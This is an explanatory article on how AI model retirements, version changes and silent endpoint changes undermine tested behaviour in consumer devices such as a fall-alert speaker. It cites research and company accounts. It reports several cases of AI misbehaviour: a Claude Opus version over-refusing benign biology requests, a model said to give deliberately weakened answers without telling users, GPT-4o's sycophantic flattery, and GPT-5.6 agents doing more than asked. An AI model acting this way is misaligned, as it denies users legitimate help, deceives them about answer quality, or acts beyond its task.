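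Some aliases are withdrawn too. OpenAI retired chatgpt-4o-latest in February 2026 instead of pointing it at a newer model. OpenAI's notice for GPT-4o itself lists only names that contain dates, although many programs use the plain name gpt-4o. Digital Matters advises readers to assume that the plain names will stop working on the same day.

A name that refers to one specific model can later become something like an alias. A maker that requested gemini-3.7-flash got that model for 56 days, but since October 8 the same request has been answered by a different model.

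### Robots and safety filters

Google's Gemini Robotics-ER models help robots understand what their cameras see and plan their actions. These models are closer to physical products than chatbots are, but their lifespans have been even shorter. Google released version 1.5 as a preview on September 25, 2025, and announced on April 14, 2026 that it would shut the model down on April 30. It released the recommended replacement, version 1.6, on the day of the announcement, so robot makers had 16 days to test it before the shutdown.

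Version 1.6 was also short-lived, with 139 days between its release and its shutdown date of August 31. Google announced that date on July 30, when it released Gemini Robotics-ER 2, so customers had 32 days' notice.

Short notice is normal for previews, and OpenAI recommends against relying on its preview models for critical work. But a robot maker that wanted this kind of model from Google had no stable version to choose. Every Robotics-ER release in the Gemini API's changelog is a preview, and so was version 2 when it appeared in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* in late October.

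OpenAI's list also includes voice models. The care-home robot described earlier holds conversations through OpenAI's Realtime API. The gpt-realtime model, released in August 2025, shuts down on January 20, 2027, just under 17 months later. OpenAI gave six months' notice.

Providers also retire the models that customers use as safety checks. A safety classifier labels text or pictures as harmful or harmless so that other software can block the harmful ones. The maker of a talking toy, for example, could use one to check each reply before a child hears it. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced the end of its text-moderation classifiers, including text-moderation-latest, on April 28, 2025, and shut them down on October 27. Customers had to switch to a newer classifier, omni-moderation. If a toy's maker had missed the deadline, the toy would have either gone quiet or spoken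 without the check, depending on how its software handled a missing verdict.

The tools for managing a change of model can disappear too. OpenAI's Evals service let customers store and run their own tests of a model, and another service stored their instructions for reuse. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that both would close on November 30. A maker that kept its fall-detection tests in Evals would have to move them during the same months it needed them to choose a successor to GPT-5, which shuts down on December 11.

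### How many changes a ten-year speaker faces

The number of times a maker will have to change models depends on three quantities. *T* is the length of time the speaker stays in use. *L* is the time from a model's release to its retirement, and *a* is the model's age when the speaker starts using it. Each model then serves the speaker for *L* − *a* months. Dividing *T* by that figure and rounding up gives the number of models the speaker needs. The first one is there from the start, so the number of forced changes is one fewer:

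forced changes = ⌈*T* / (*L* − *a*)⌉ − 1

The half-brackets mean "round up". Suppose a speaker lasts ten years, or 120 months, and each model lasts 18 months, as at Microsoft. If the maker adopts every model on its release day, the speaker needs 120 / 18 = 6.7 models, which rounds up to seven, so the maker has to change models six times. If each model is already six months old when the maker adopts it, it serves for only 12 months, and the speaker needs ten models and nine changes.

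| Life of each model | Adopted at release | Adopted at 3 months | Adopted at 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months (Anthropic's usual minimum) | 9 | 13 | 19 |
| 18 months (Microsoft's rule) | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| 24 months | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 48 months (about as long as whisper-1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first column is unrealistic, because a careful maker needs time to test a model before relying on it. Waiting for the provider to choose a replacement also takes time. Microsoft names the official successor only 90 to 120 days before the old model retires, so that customers don't commit to a model that is already out of date. Judging by the date in its name, GPT-5.1 was four and a half months old when it replaced GPT-4o. If the maker adopted each model at that age, and each model lasted 18 months, the speaker would go through eight model changes.

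The formula assumes that every model lasts equally long and that the maker uses each one until its last day. A maker that leaves a month early, to be safe, loses a month of use from every model. With an 18-month life and adoption at six months, that raises the number of changes from nine to ten. A maker can also reduce the number by choosing models that seem likely to last. Gemini 3.7 Flash's 56 days would imply 65 changes in ten years, but presumably no maker would put up with that for long.

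A product line also has to work for longer than any single speaker. If the maker sells the speaker for three years and each one lasts ten, its server must support the product for 13 years. If each model is available for 18 months and the maker adopts it six months in, the maker can use each model for only a year, and withdrawals will force it to change models 12 times. The last buyers' speakers will start out on a different model from the one the maker tested before launch.

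## What tested behaviour is and why a replacement model can lose it

Suppose the maker of the fall-alert speaker tested it before launch and found that it recognised 98 of every 100 falls. Two years later, a different model answers the speaker's requests. According to the third premise, the 98% figure no longer applies, because the maker tested the speaker with the old model.

This would hardly matter if each new model handled every case the old one did, a property software engineers call backward compatibility. Research since 2019 has found that updates to AI models often lack it, even when the new model is better on average.

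### A claim about a whole configuration

A test result is a statistical claim. "It recognises 98% of falls" means that a certain configuration gave the right answer 98% of the time on a certain range of inputs, and that the maker expects about the same rate on further inputs of that kind. If *c* is the configuration and *D* the range of inputs, the maker wants to know

*p*(*c*, *D*) = the probability that *c* correctly handles a case drawn from *D*

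and the test provides an estimate. A result from quiet bedrooms says little about a kitchen with the radio on, because *D* is different. Changing the model changes *c*.

The configuration includes everything between the microphone and the phone call. A new model replaces only the weights, but several other parts work well only with the old weights.

| Part | What happens when the model changes |
|---|---|
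| Weights | They are new |
| Instruction | The text stays the same, but the new model may follow it differently |
| Settings, such as temperature | The new model may not accept them |
| Tools the model can use, such as placing a call | They stay the same, but the model may use them more or less often |
| Answer form | It stays the same, but the model may fill it in differently |
| Provider's filters | They may change too |
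| Maker's final rule | The code stays the same, but it suits the old model's habits |
| Gate and range of inputs | They stay the same |

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint chose a successor to Claude 3 Haiku, which was approaching retirement, for a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. The system needs its answers in XML, a strict text format that other programs can read. Two candidates, both open models from OpenAI, couldn't produce it consistently, so the team dropped them before checking whether their answers were right. A third, Qwen3-32B, had similar trouble until the team added examples of correct output to the instruction. Otherwise, the old instruction worked surprisingly well with new models, and most attempts to improve it for one of them brought no clear gain.

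Senecta's final rule, which ignores reported falls that end on furniture, makes sense with a model that tends to mistake sitting down heavily for falling. With a model that seldom makes this mistake but sometimes writes "sofa" when a person is lying on the floor beside one, the same rule would suppress alarms for real falls.

### New failures behind a better average

Suppose the maker has 10,000 test cases. The old model fails 200 of them and the new one fails 100, so the failure rate drops from 2% to 1%. The maker then compares the two models case by case:

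| | New model passes | New model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model passes | 9,740 | 60 | 9,800 |
| Old model fails | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Total | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |

A new failure is a test case that the old model handled correctly and its replacement gets wrong. The replacement has 60 new failures here, more than half of its errors.

The two failure rates aren't enough to calculate this number. The change in total failures equals new failures minus repaired ones, here 60 − 160 = −100. No new failures and 100 repairs would give the same result, as would 100 new failures and 200 repairs.

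New failures matter because people have already adapted to the old ones. Perhaps the maker knew that the old model missed falls while the shower was running, and so supplied a waterproof pull cord for the bathroom. The new model detects falls while the shower is running but misses people who slide slowly off the bed, where there is no cord. No other safeguard was designed for the 60 new failures.

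*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will return to hospital. The system is 95% accurate, and the doctor has learned to trust it about elderly patients. Its developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and may now make wrong decisions about some of them.

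They measure the problem with a compatibility score, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. For the speaker, the score is 9,740 / 9,800, or 99.4%. But when they trained a simple model to predict deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000, the second version was better overall but kept only 40% of the first one's correct answers.

In another experiment, researchers paid online workers to sort objects with the help of an AI assistant that was right 80% of the time. Halfway through the 150 rounds, the assistant's accuracy rose to 85% for some workers. Those whose improved assistant made new kinds of mistakes did worse than workers whose assistant hadn't improved, because they had to relearn when to trust it. A family that knows which mistakes its smart speaker tends to make is in a similar position after an update, except that they may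 not have been told about it.

In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), Yan, Xiong and colleagues studied the same thing in programs that recognise pictures, and called new failures "negative flips". They trained two networks of the same design on the same pictures, varying only the random starting weights. Both networks were 78.3% accurate, yet they differed on 10.4% of the test pictures. If each network was right on half of those pictures, replacing one with the other would produce new failures on 5.2% of the test pictures without changing overall accuracy.

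This happens because training reduces the average error without determining which cases the remaining errors fall on. Even replacing AlexNet, an early network, with the much more accurate ResNet-152 produced new failures on 3% of pictures.

A company that trains models can reduce the number of new failures. Yan and colleagues trained a new network to agree with the old one, especially on pictures the old one had classified correctly. This cut new failures from 6.44% to 2.35% of pictures and left overall accuracy almost unchanged. But a device maker doesn't train the hosted model it uses, and the provider would also have to preserve what worked for thousands of other customers.

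### What happens when commercial models change

Xu and Wu (2026) made the most careful measurement for hosted models in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*. They compared GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 questions, changing only the model name in each request. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, they put every question to each model 50 times, for a total of 135,000 answers. They counted a question as reliably worse if the new model's success rate was at least 20 percentage points lower and the difference was statistically significant.

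| Change of model | Test | Change in average (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
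| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every change of model, including a direct move from GPT-5.4 to Sol, reliably improved the answers to some questions and reliably worsened the answers to others. To check whether this was noise, Xu and Wu shuffled the labels on the answers 1,000 times and reran the analysis. In at least 95% of the shuffles, no question appeared to change.

Much of the decline in following instructions was in formatting. When the scoring allowed small departures from the required format, the 3.9-point drop from GPT-5.5 to Sol shrank to 0.04 points. Such departures might not bother a person reading the answers, but they matter for the speaker because its server requires an exact format and may treat an answer it can't read as no answer.

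These percentages probably overstate what a maker would see on an easy task. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models still made mistakes, and rejected some popular tests because the models' answers to most questions were almost always right or almost always wrong. A model that already recognised nearly every fall would have less room to change.

New failures can also cluster in particular subjects. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared two pairs of small, downloadable models, asking each model 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times. The average score rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, but the newer models did reliably worse on 10.3% and 12.7% of questions respectively. Llama got worse at physics while improving in economics, law and psychology. Qwen got worse at law. The evidence for Qwen is weaker, because Cacioli found that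 chance could have produced as many deteriorations as Qwen showed. The equivalent for the speaker would be a model that improves overall but gets worse at, say, handling falls on carpet, so a few households would suffer most of the harm.

An appliance that takes actions as well as recognising things can fail in another way. Toloka, which also publishes model rankings, tested AI agents on 711 office tasks, five times each, in its July 2026 study *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting*. A task counted as a success only if the database ended in exactly the correct state. With matched settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 4 points below GPT-5.5, and the related model Terra scored 7 to 9 points below, although both had beaten GPT-5.5 on most public tests.

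Toloka then examined the tasks that GPT-5.5 had reliably completed and GPT-5.6 reliably failed. In two-thirds of them, GPT-5.6 wrote a wrong value or did more than it should have, such as opening a duplicate case or continuing to act after taking the right action. A smart speaker with the same fault might call for help correctly and then cancel the call. Toloka tested the two models months apart and could not rule out unseen changes on OpenAI's side.

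*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that the best way to predict which requests a new model will get wrong depends on the update. In one update the new model's confidence caught 40% of the new failures, and in another it caught none. Sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model gave a clear gain in only one of three trials, and a maker can't do this once the provider has retired the old model.

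### Safety behaviour from one version to the next

Researchers have found similar changes in how models handle dangerous subjects. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus on 141 biology research prompts. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 refused the same prompts. Version 4.7 refused those and 23 more, of which 21 were benign, raising the refusal rate for benign requests from 32.9% to 76.6%. The rate for "dual-use" requests, which could serve harmful ends, stayed the same because the earlier versions already refused all of them.

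The uneventful upgrade from 4.5 to 4.6 could easily have persuaded a customer that testing each new version was a waste of time. For an appliance, an unnecessary refusal is a failure. A talking medicine dispenser that won't discuss doses is useless, even if refusing may seem cautious to the provider.

Changes can also go in the other direction. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, measured how often models gave potentially harmful answers to prompts about suicide and self-harm. GPT-5 did so 12% of the time, GPT-5.1 44% and GPT-5.2 29%. Most of these researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes a mental-health chatbot that did better in the comparison. Every model scored close to 100% on two of their other tests, so a customer relying on either of those would not have noticed the change.

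A replacement model can also be better in one respect and worse in another. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, ran GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini through 14 scripted conversations with distressed people. On a ten-point scale, the average score for detecting a crisis rose from 8.41 with GPT-4o to 9.20 with GPT-5-mini, while the score for avoiding harmful advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28 and the overall score barely changed.

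Scores for individual conversations changed much more. When a child disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o's score for crisis detection fell as low as 3.6, while GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8. In a conversation about panic attacks, the advice score fell from 9.68 to 7.64. The exact figures should be read with some caution, because the researchers scored the answers with their own automated product and GPT-5-mini is a small model rather than GPT-4o's direct successor.

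Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) used human raters instead in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, which tested four models, and later their successors, on 726 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave harmful answers more often than their predecessors, while the newer Pixtral and Qwen models gave them less often.

None of these studies involved falls or household devices, so we can't use them to predict how many falls a new model would miss. But they suggest that a safety behaviour may not survive a change of model even if the provider considers it important. Providers surely consider suicide prevention important, and test results for it still rose and fell between versions.

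### The cost of testing again

A maker that can't assume the old result still holds has to test again, and rare failures take many trials to rule out. If a model fails at a rate *p*, the probability that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, the maker needs enough failure-free trials to bring that probability down to 5%:

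*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, this gives 2,995 trials, or about 3,000. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. One failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4,700 trials, and two raise it to about 6,300.

The trials must also include enough of the events the device is meant to detect. To show that the speaker misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 falls, the maker needs to test it on 3,000 falls. Three thousand clips of everyday life, mostly slammed doors and dropped pans, can show only that false alarms are rare. Stamatis and colleagues had this problem when they checked 600 randomly chosen conversations with their company's chatbot. They found no conversation in which the chatbot failed to offer help to someone at risk, which by the rule of three puts such failures below 0.5% of all conversations. However, only six of the 600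 conversations involved a person at risk. Their automated detector caught all six, but the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate ran from 54% to 100%.

Running the model is the cheap part. At the list price Junca and Junca gave for a typical home clip, 3,000 clips cost about $27. Running each clip through the model 50 times, as Xu and Wu did with their questions, would cost about $1,400.

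Obtaining 3,000 recordings of falls costs far more. If volunteers can stage 20 falls an hour, the recordings take 150 hours, and healthy volunteers landing on mats may not fall the way a frail person does. The maker can reuse the recordings for every later model. However, if a new model fails some clips and the maker adjusts the instruction until the model passes them, a perfect score on the same clips no longer shows that failures are rare, because the maker has fitted the instruction to those clips. The maker then needs new recordings.

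All this has to happen again for each replacement. A speaker that goes through nine forced changes in ten years needs 27,000 trials after launch, even if the maker never has to repeat a test on the same replacement.

Staff time may be the tightest limit. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the software company Tursio took a couple of months the first time it adapted its instructions to a new model. Later changes took a couple of weeks with a stored set of tests and a fixed procedure. Anthropic promises only 60 days' notice, so a first attempt as slow as Tursio's could take all of it.

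Real migrations are tested with far fewer than 3,000 trials. Casey and colleagues drew 51 questions from Verint's own material and 400 from public collections, half of which they later discarded as unsuitable for checking their scoring. They reported the resulting uncertainty, and a wrong answer in their system is less serious than a missed fall. A perfect score on 51 cases shows only that the failure rate is below about 6%.

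### Tests that are hard to repeat

A fair comparison changes only the model. Providers have made this harder by removing settings such as temperature and top_p. Top_p limits the model to the most likely next pieces of text that together make up a chosen share of the probability. With the temperature at zero, a model usually gives much the same answer to the same clip each time, so a single run is fairly informative.

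Anthropic has removed both settings from the latest version of its API and advises customers to guide the model through its instructions instead. Earlier versions of the API already rejected unusual values for Anthropic's newer models. The three OpenAI models that Xu and Wu tested don't accept a temperature either. Kim found projects where changing the model's name didn't restore service, because the replacement rejected a temperature or a limit on the answer's length.

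A maker that tested its old model at a temperature of zero therefore can't test the new one in the same way. If the new model does worse, the cause could be its weights or the extra randomness. The maker also has to run each clip several times. Across all their comparisons, Xu and Wu found 202 cases in which a question had become reliably worse. When they looked at only one randomly chosen answer from each model, they saw 87 of the 202 as new failures, plus 88 apparent failures that didn't meet their standard for a real one. Cacioli found that single answers missed 42% of the real changes between the two Llama models, even with the temperature at zero. So a temperature of zero was never a complete solution, but it did let makers test with fewer runs.

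Test tools can also be withdrawn. OpenAI scheduled Evals, its testing service, to close on November 30, 2026. Its guide to the service calls such tests essential, "especially when upgrading or trying new models". OpenAI made stored tests read-only a month before the closing date. It directs customers to another tool, Promptfoo, and its migration guide explains how to recreate each test there by hand. Customers can keep their test cases but must rewrite the rules for marking answers, and a small difference in marking can look like a difference between models.

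Marking is a particular problem when another AI model does it. A fall detector's answers are easy to mark because each clip either shows a fall or doesn't, but the maker of a talking toy might use a hosted model to judge whether each reply is suitable for a child. That judge will also be retired one day. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared successive models as judges of search results. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was a better judge overall than version 3.1, but it misjudged 5.7% of the cases that the older version had judged correctly. If a toy maker replaced both the toy's model and the judge at once, it couldn't tell which replacement had changed the marks.

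Makers can avoid some of this. OpenAI advises customers to send representative requests to both models and compare the results before switching. This works only while the old model is available, so a careful maker would run its whole test set on the old model and save the answers before the retirement date. If the provider replaces the model automatically, the maker may learn of the change too late to do so.

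### Whether newer models are safer anyway

OpenAI and Anthropic both introduce their retirement policies by saying that they are launching "safer and more capable" models. If they are right, replacing a speaker's model should usually make the speaker safer, and keeping the old model because of its test results would be a mistake.

A good deal of evidence supports this. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) scored models on undesirable tendencies, such as flattering people in authority. Across four major version changes, the newer model scored better in 26 of 30 comparisons. Toloka's study found improvements in 11 of the 12 upgrades it examined within a model family, with a decline only from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6. At Verint, most of the candidates that could produce the right format answered correctly more often than Claude 3 Haiku. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic recommends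 as the replacement, was ahead by an estimated 8 to 13 percentage points.

Staying with the same family of models may also limit unexpected changes in behaviour. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that models' tendency to refuse or comply varied less between generations of a family than between families. From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, for example, the rate of unnecessary refusals rose only from 6.6% to 8.6%.

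Some reported declines come from using too few test scenarios. An early draft of *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had become worse at holding back from giving advice. That result rested on four shared scenarios, and on properly matched data the model had improved. Most model families in the study improved steadily. The exception was GPT-5, which became much worse at holding back from advice, although its overall score concealed the decline.

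So a replacement probably reduces the total number of failures more often than not, but whether it reduces harm depends partly on the other safeguards around the model. In the 10,000 cases, safeguards such as the bathroom pull cord might catch a share *s* of the old model's failures and none of the 60 new ones. Then 200(1 − *s*) failures would get through with the old model and 40(1 − *s*) + 60 with the new one. Without other safeguards, the new model halves the number, from 200 to 100. But once *s* exceeds 62.5%, the new model is more dangerous. At 80%, for example, 40 failures get through with the old model and 68 with the new one. Makers who carefully studied the old model's weaknesses and built around them therefore have the most to lose from an untested replacement.

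Which failures the new model removes also matters, because a missed fall is much worse than a false alarm. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 cases are falls. The old model misses 20 of them and raises 180 false alarms, while the new model misses 50 and raises 50 false alarms. The new model makes half as many errors in total, so a provider could truthfully call it more accurate, but it misses two and a half times as many falls.

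## How behaviour changes while the model's name stays the same

A maker that switches models at least knows it has something to test. But the speaker can also keep requesting the same model and get different answers, and the history of connected devices offers little guidance about that.

### A file and a name

A firmware image is a file, and anyone who has it can check whether it has changed by computing its hash, a short string of characters that almost certainly differs if even one bit of the file does. The maker can also sign the file cryptographically, so that the device runs only versions it approved. If a thermostat misbehaves after six years, an engineer can confirm that it still contains the program that passed the original tests, load a stored copy into another thermostat and try to reproduce the fault.

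The maker of the fall-alert speaker has only the model's name and a record of its past answers. If the speaker misses a fall in March, an engineer can send the same clip again in April, but can't confirm that the same weights and software are processing it.

In principle, a provider could supply something like a hash with each answer. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions two attempts at this. zkLLM produces a mathematical proof that a particular model gave a particular answer, but the proof takes several minutes for a model with 13 billion weights. TOPLOC takes much less computation but works only if the provider cooperates.

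### What can change

The provider can train a model further and serve the new weights under the old name. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o in ChatGPT, releasing five major updates to the model in its first year.

A provider can also keep the weights but store them less precisely, which is called quantization. Rounding each weight from 16 bits to eight, for example, halves the memory the model needs and makes it cheaper to run, but slightly changes nearly every number in the model.

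The software and chips that run the weights can change too. In December 2025, a monitoring system flagged a change at Parasail, a company that hosts models. Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed, according to *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026).

Many AI products also put hidden instructions, known as a system prompt, before whatever the user writes. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, ran with altered system prompts on three occasions in 2025. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

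A hidden instruction can make a model's answers worse even when it seems harmless. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic instructed its programming assistant, Claude Code, to keep final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no problem, but a broader set later showed a 3% drop on one measure, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after introducing it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes two other changes that spring, one of which made the assistant lose its earlier reasoning. None of the three changes applied to the API, so they would not have affected a speaker that called the models directly. They did apply to Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit other companies use to build their own products.

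Finally, the provider can adjust its filters. Anthropic runs automated safety checks on every request to Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, and some requests that trigger them go to a less capable model or get no answer. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger them. Similar checks on Claude Fable 5 cover many questions about toxicology and drug design, and Anthropic updated the biology filter on August 6, 2026, about two months after the model's release. If someone asks a talking medicine dispenser about doses, a question that passed the filter in July might trigger it after the update.

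According to Fortune (2026), a paragraph in a 319-page safety document disclosed that, as a safeguard, Fable 5 would give deliberately weakened answers to some requests about cutting-edge AI development without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and said that flagged requests would visibly go to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. According to the software developer Simon Willison, customers who use the API would also get a reason for each refusal. Device makers could then count the refusals, which they couldn't do with weakened answers that looked like ordinary ones.

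### Why identical requests can get different answers

Suppose nobody changes anything. The same clip can still produce "fall" on Monday and "no fall" on Tuesday.

Some of this randomness is deliberate. A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = e^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

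Here *T* is the temperature. If the only options are "fall", which scores 2, and "no fall", which scores 1, the model chooses "fall" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. That share approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero.

The remaining changes are accidental. Providers save money by processing requests from many customers together in batches, whose size depends on how busy the service is. A different batch size can change the order in which a chip adds up numbers, and the order can change the total because computers round after each step. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Successive requests may also go to different chips. As a result, even the probabilities a model assigns to possible replies fluctuate. When Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" repeatedly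 over two weeks in August 2025, these probabilities kept varying around their averages.

With the temperature at zero, such a small variation doesn't change the answer for a clip on which "fall" scores far higher than the other answer, but it can when the two are almost tied. A single changed answer therefore doesn't prove that the provider changed something.

### Detecting a change from outside

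The best-known early work on changing models is by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who reported in 2023 that the behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had shifted substantially over several months, including in accuracy, formatting and safety. They compared versions that OpenAI openly offered as different, so their results don't show that any one version changed in secret. In a more relevant study in 2022, before large language models were in wide use, the same researchers found significant shifts in a third of the machine-learning APIs they tested.

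Repeating full tests often enough to catch a hidden change is expensive. One project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day at a cost of $5 a day and stopped after 40 days.

Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper signal. Some APIs will return, along with the chosen token, the logarithms of the probabilities of the five to 20 likeliest tokens. A change to the weights usually shifts all of these numbers a little, even when the chosen token stays the same. The test works as follows:

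1. Send the letter "x" and ask for one token of reply, with its list of log probabilities. Repeat this *N* times.
2. Do the same at a later date.
3. If a token is missing from one reply's list, give it the lowest value on that list.
4. For each token, average its log probability over the first set of replies and over the second.
5. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all the tokens. Call the result *S*.
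6. Mix the two sets of replies together, split them at random into two new sets, and calculate *S* again. Repeat this many times.

If only a tiny share of the random splits gives an *S* as large as the real one, something has probably changed. This method, called a permutation test, doesn't require knowing in advance how much the numbers normally vary.

The researchers tested the method on five small models that they could alter. It detected changes as small as a single step of further training on one example, but changes made with LoRA, a lighter form of training, were hard to detect with any method they tried. Hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 and $332 for the two alternatives they tested.

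They then monitored 189 endpoints, each being one model as offered by one provider, every hour for more than four months. Because they couldn't know when a real change had occurred, they set a stricter rule than the permutation test. They compared each run of 24 hourly replies with the next, and counted a change only if *S* exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An *S* of 1.0 means a typical token on the list became about 2.7 times more or less likely, so they ignored small shifts.

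Even so, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. They asked four of the companies about earlier cases. Two didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

Of the 37 changes, 34 were in open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Publishing the weights evidently doesn't guarantee stability when another company runs them. Of the other three changes, two were at Microsoft's Azure and one was at xAI. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none. The average across all providers was 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, compared with about 0.27 for xAI, Azure and OpenAI together.

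Over ten years, the fall-alert speaker would undergo eight or nine such changes at the first rate, about as many as the replacements forced by model retirements, and two or three at the second. The lower figure is probably the better guide for a maker that buys from a large developer, although the data include nothing from Anthropic or Google.

### Methods that need only the answers

Most APIs don't return log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues could reach 710 endpoints through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, and only 23% returned them. Providers can also make the test harder to run. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring replies of at least 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked one-token requests there but not on OpenAI's own API.

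*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model by looking for near-ties between tokens. At a temperature of zero, most inputs always produce the same first token, and a small change to the model doesn't change that token. For a few inputs, which the paper calls "border inputs", two tokens are so close that the reply starts sometimes with one and sometimes with the other. A tiny change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and one of the two tokens disappears from the replies.

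The B3IT method finds border inputs by sending short random texts three times each and keeping those that get different replies. It records 50 replies to each of five border inputs, later collects three new replies to each, and compares them with the first 50. In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, eight showed changes that lasted at least four days. The hosting company Together AI had announced one of these changes in its public changelog. On January 29, 2026, it redirected requests for a Mistral model with seven billion weights to a different one with 14 billion.

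Clips of falls can also be border inputs. When someone slides slowly from a chair to the floor, "fall" and "no fall" may be almost equally likely outputs, so a model change too small to alter the answer for an obvious fall could still flip this one. B3IT also works best at a temperature of zero, which some newer models no longer accept.

Stability Monitor, the system that flagged Parasail's hardware switch, takes a broader sample. It sends a fixed set of prompts, 800 requests in all, converts the replies into lists of numbers and measures how far they have shifted as a group since the last baseline. Leshin and colleagues tested it by changing a model they ran themselves. It detected a new model, a new version, different software and coarser rounding at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In live use, stability varied widely between companies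 hosting the same model, Kimi K2. The monitor found no changes in November 2025 in the version hosted by Moonshot, which created the model, while nearly every check of DeepInfra's version registered one.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests for outright fraud, in which a reseller charges for one model and supplies a cheaper one. When asked to pick a number or a colour at random, each model gives some answers more often than others. The auditor asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the answers with 5,000 stored ones from a trusted source. The test clearly told the two models apart in all 240 pairings of 16 models. But it also often gave a false alarm when the model was the right one and only its instructions or settings had changed.

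| Method | What it requires | What it detected in trials | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | An API that returns log probabilities | Changes as small as one training step | $0.14 a year for hourly checks |
| B3IT | A temperature at or near zero | Small changes, slightly less reliably | $2.20 a year for hourly checks |
| Stability Monitor | Nothing beyond ordinary replies | New model, version, software or precision | 800 short requests per check |
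| Miao and colleagues' audit | Stored answers from a trusted source | A different model, and often changed instructions | $0.003 to $0.048 per check |

A device maker could afford all four. None of them measures how well a model recognises falls, so an alarm would only be a reason for the maker to run its own tests again. They can also miss changes that matter. For example, if a provider changed how its software splits a video into still pictures, the replies to a one-letter text would presumably stay the same.

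### Two incidents the companies described themselves

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated the version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT users talk to, and the new version was clearly more sycophantic than the old one. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

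The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including one that trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery.

The new version did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead with the launch. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes that decision as "the wrong call". The company that trained the model missed the problem, so a device maker with a few hundred fall clips could easily miss one in its own product.

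This was an update to a consumer app, where OpenAI routinely changes the model, and OpenAI's account doesn't mention the dated versions it sells through its API. The update is therefore a better warning for a talking-toy maker that relies on an alias than for one that uses a pinned version.

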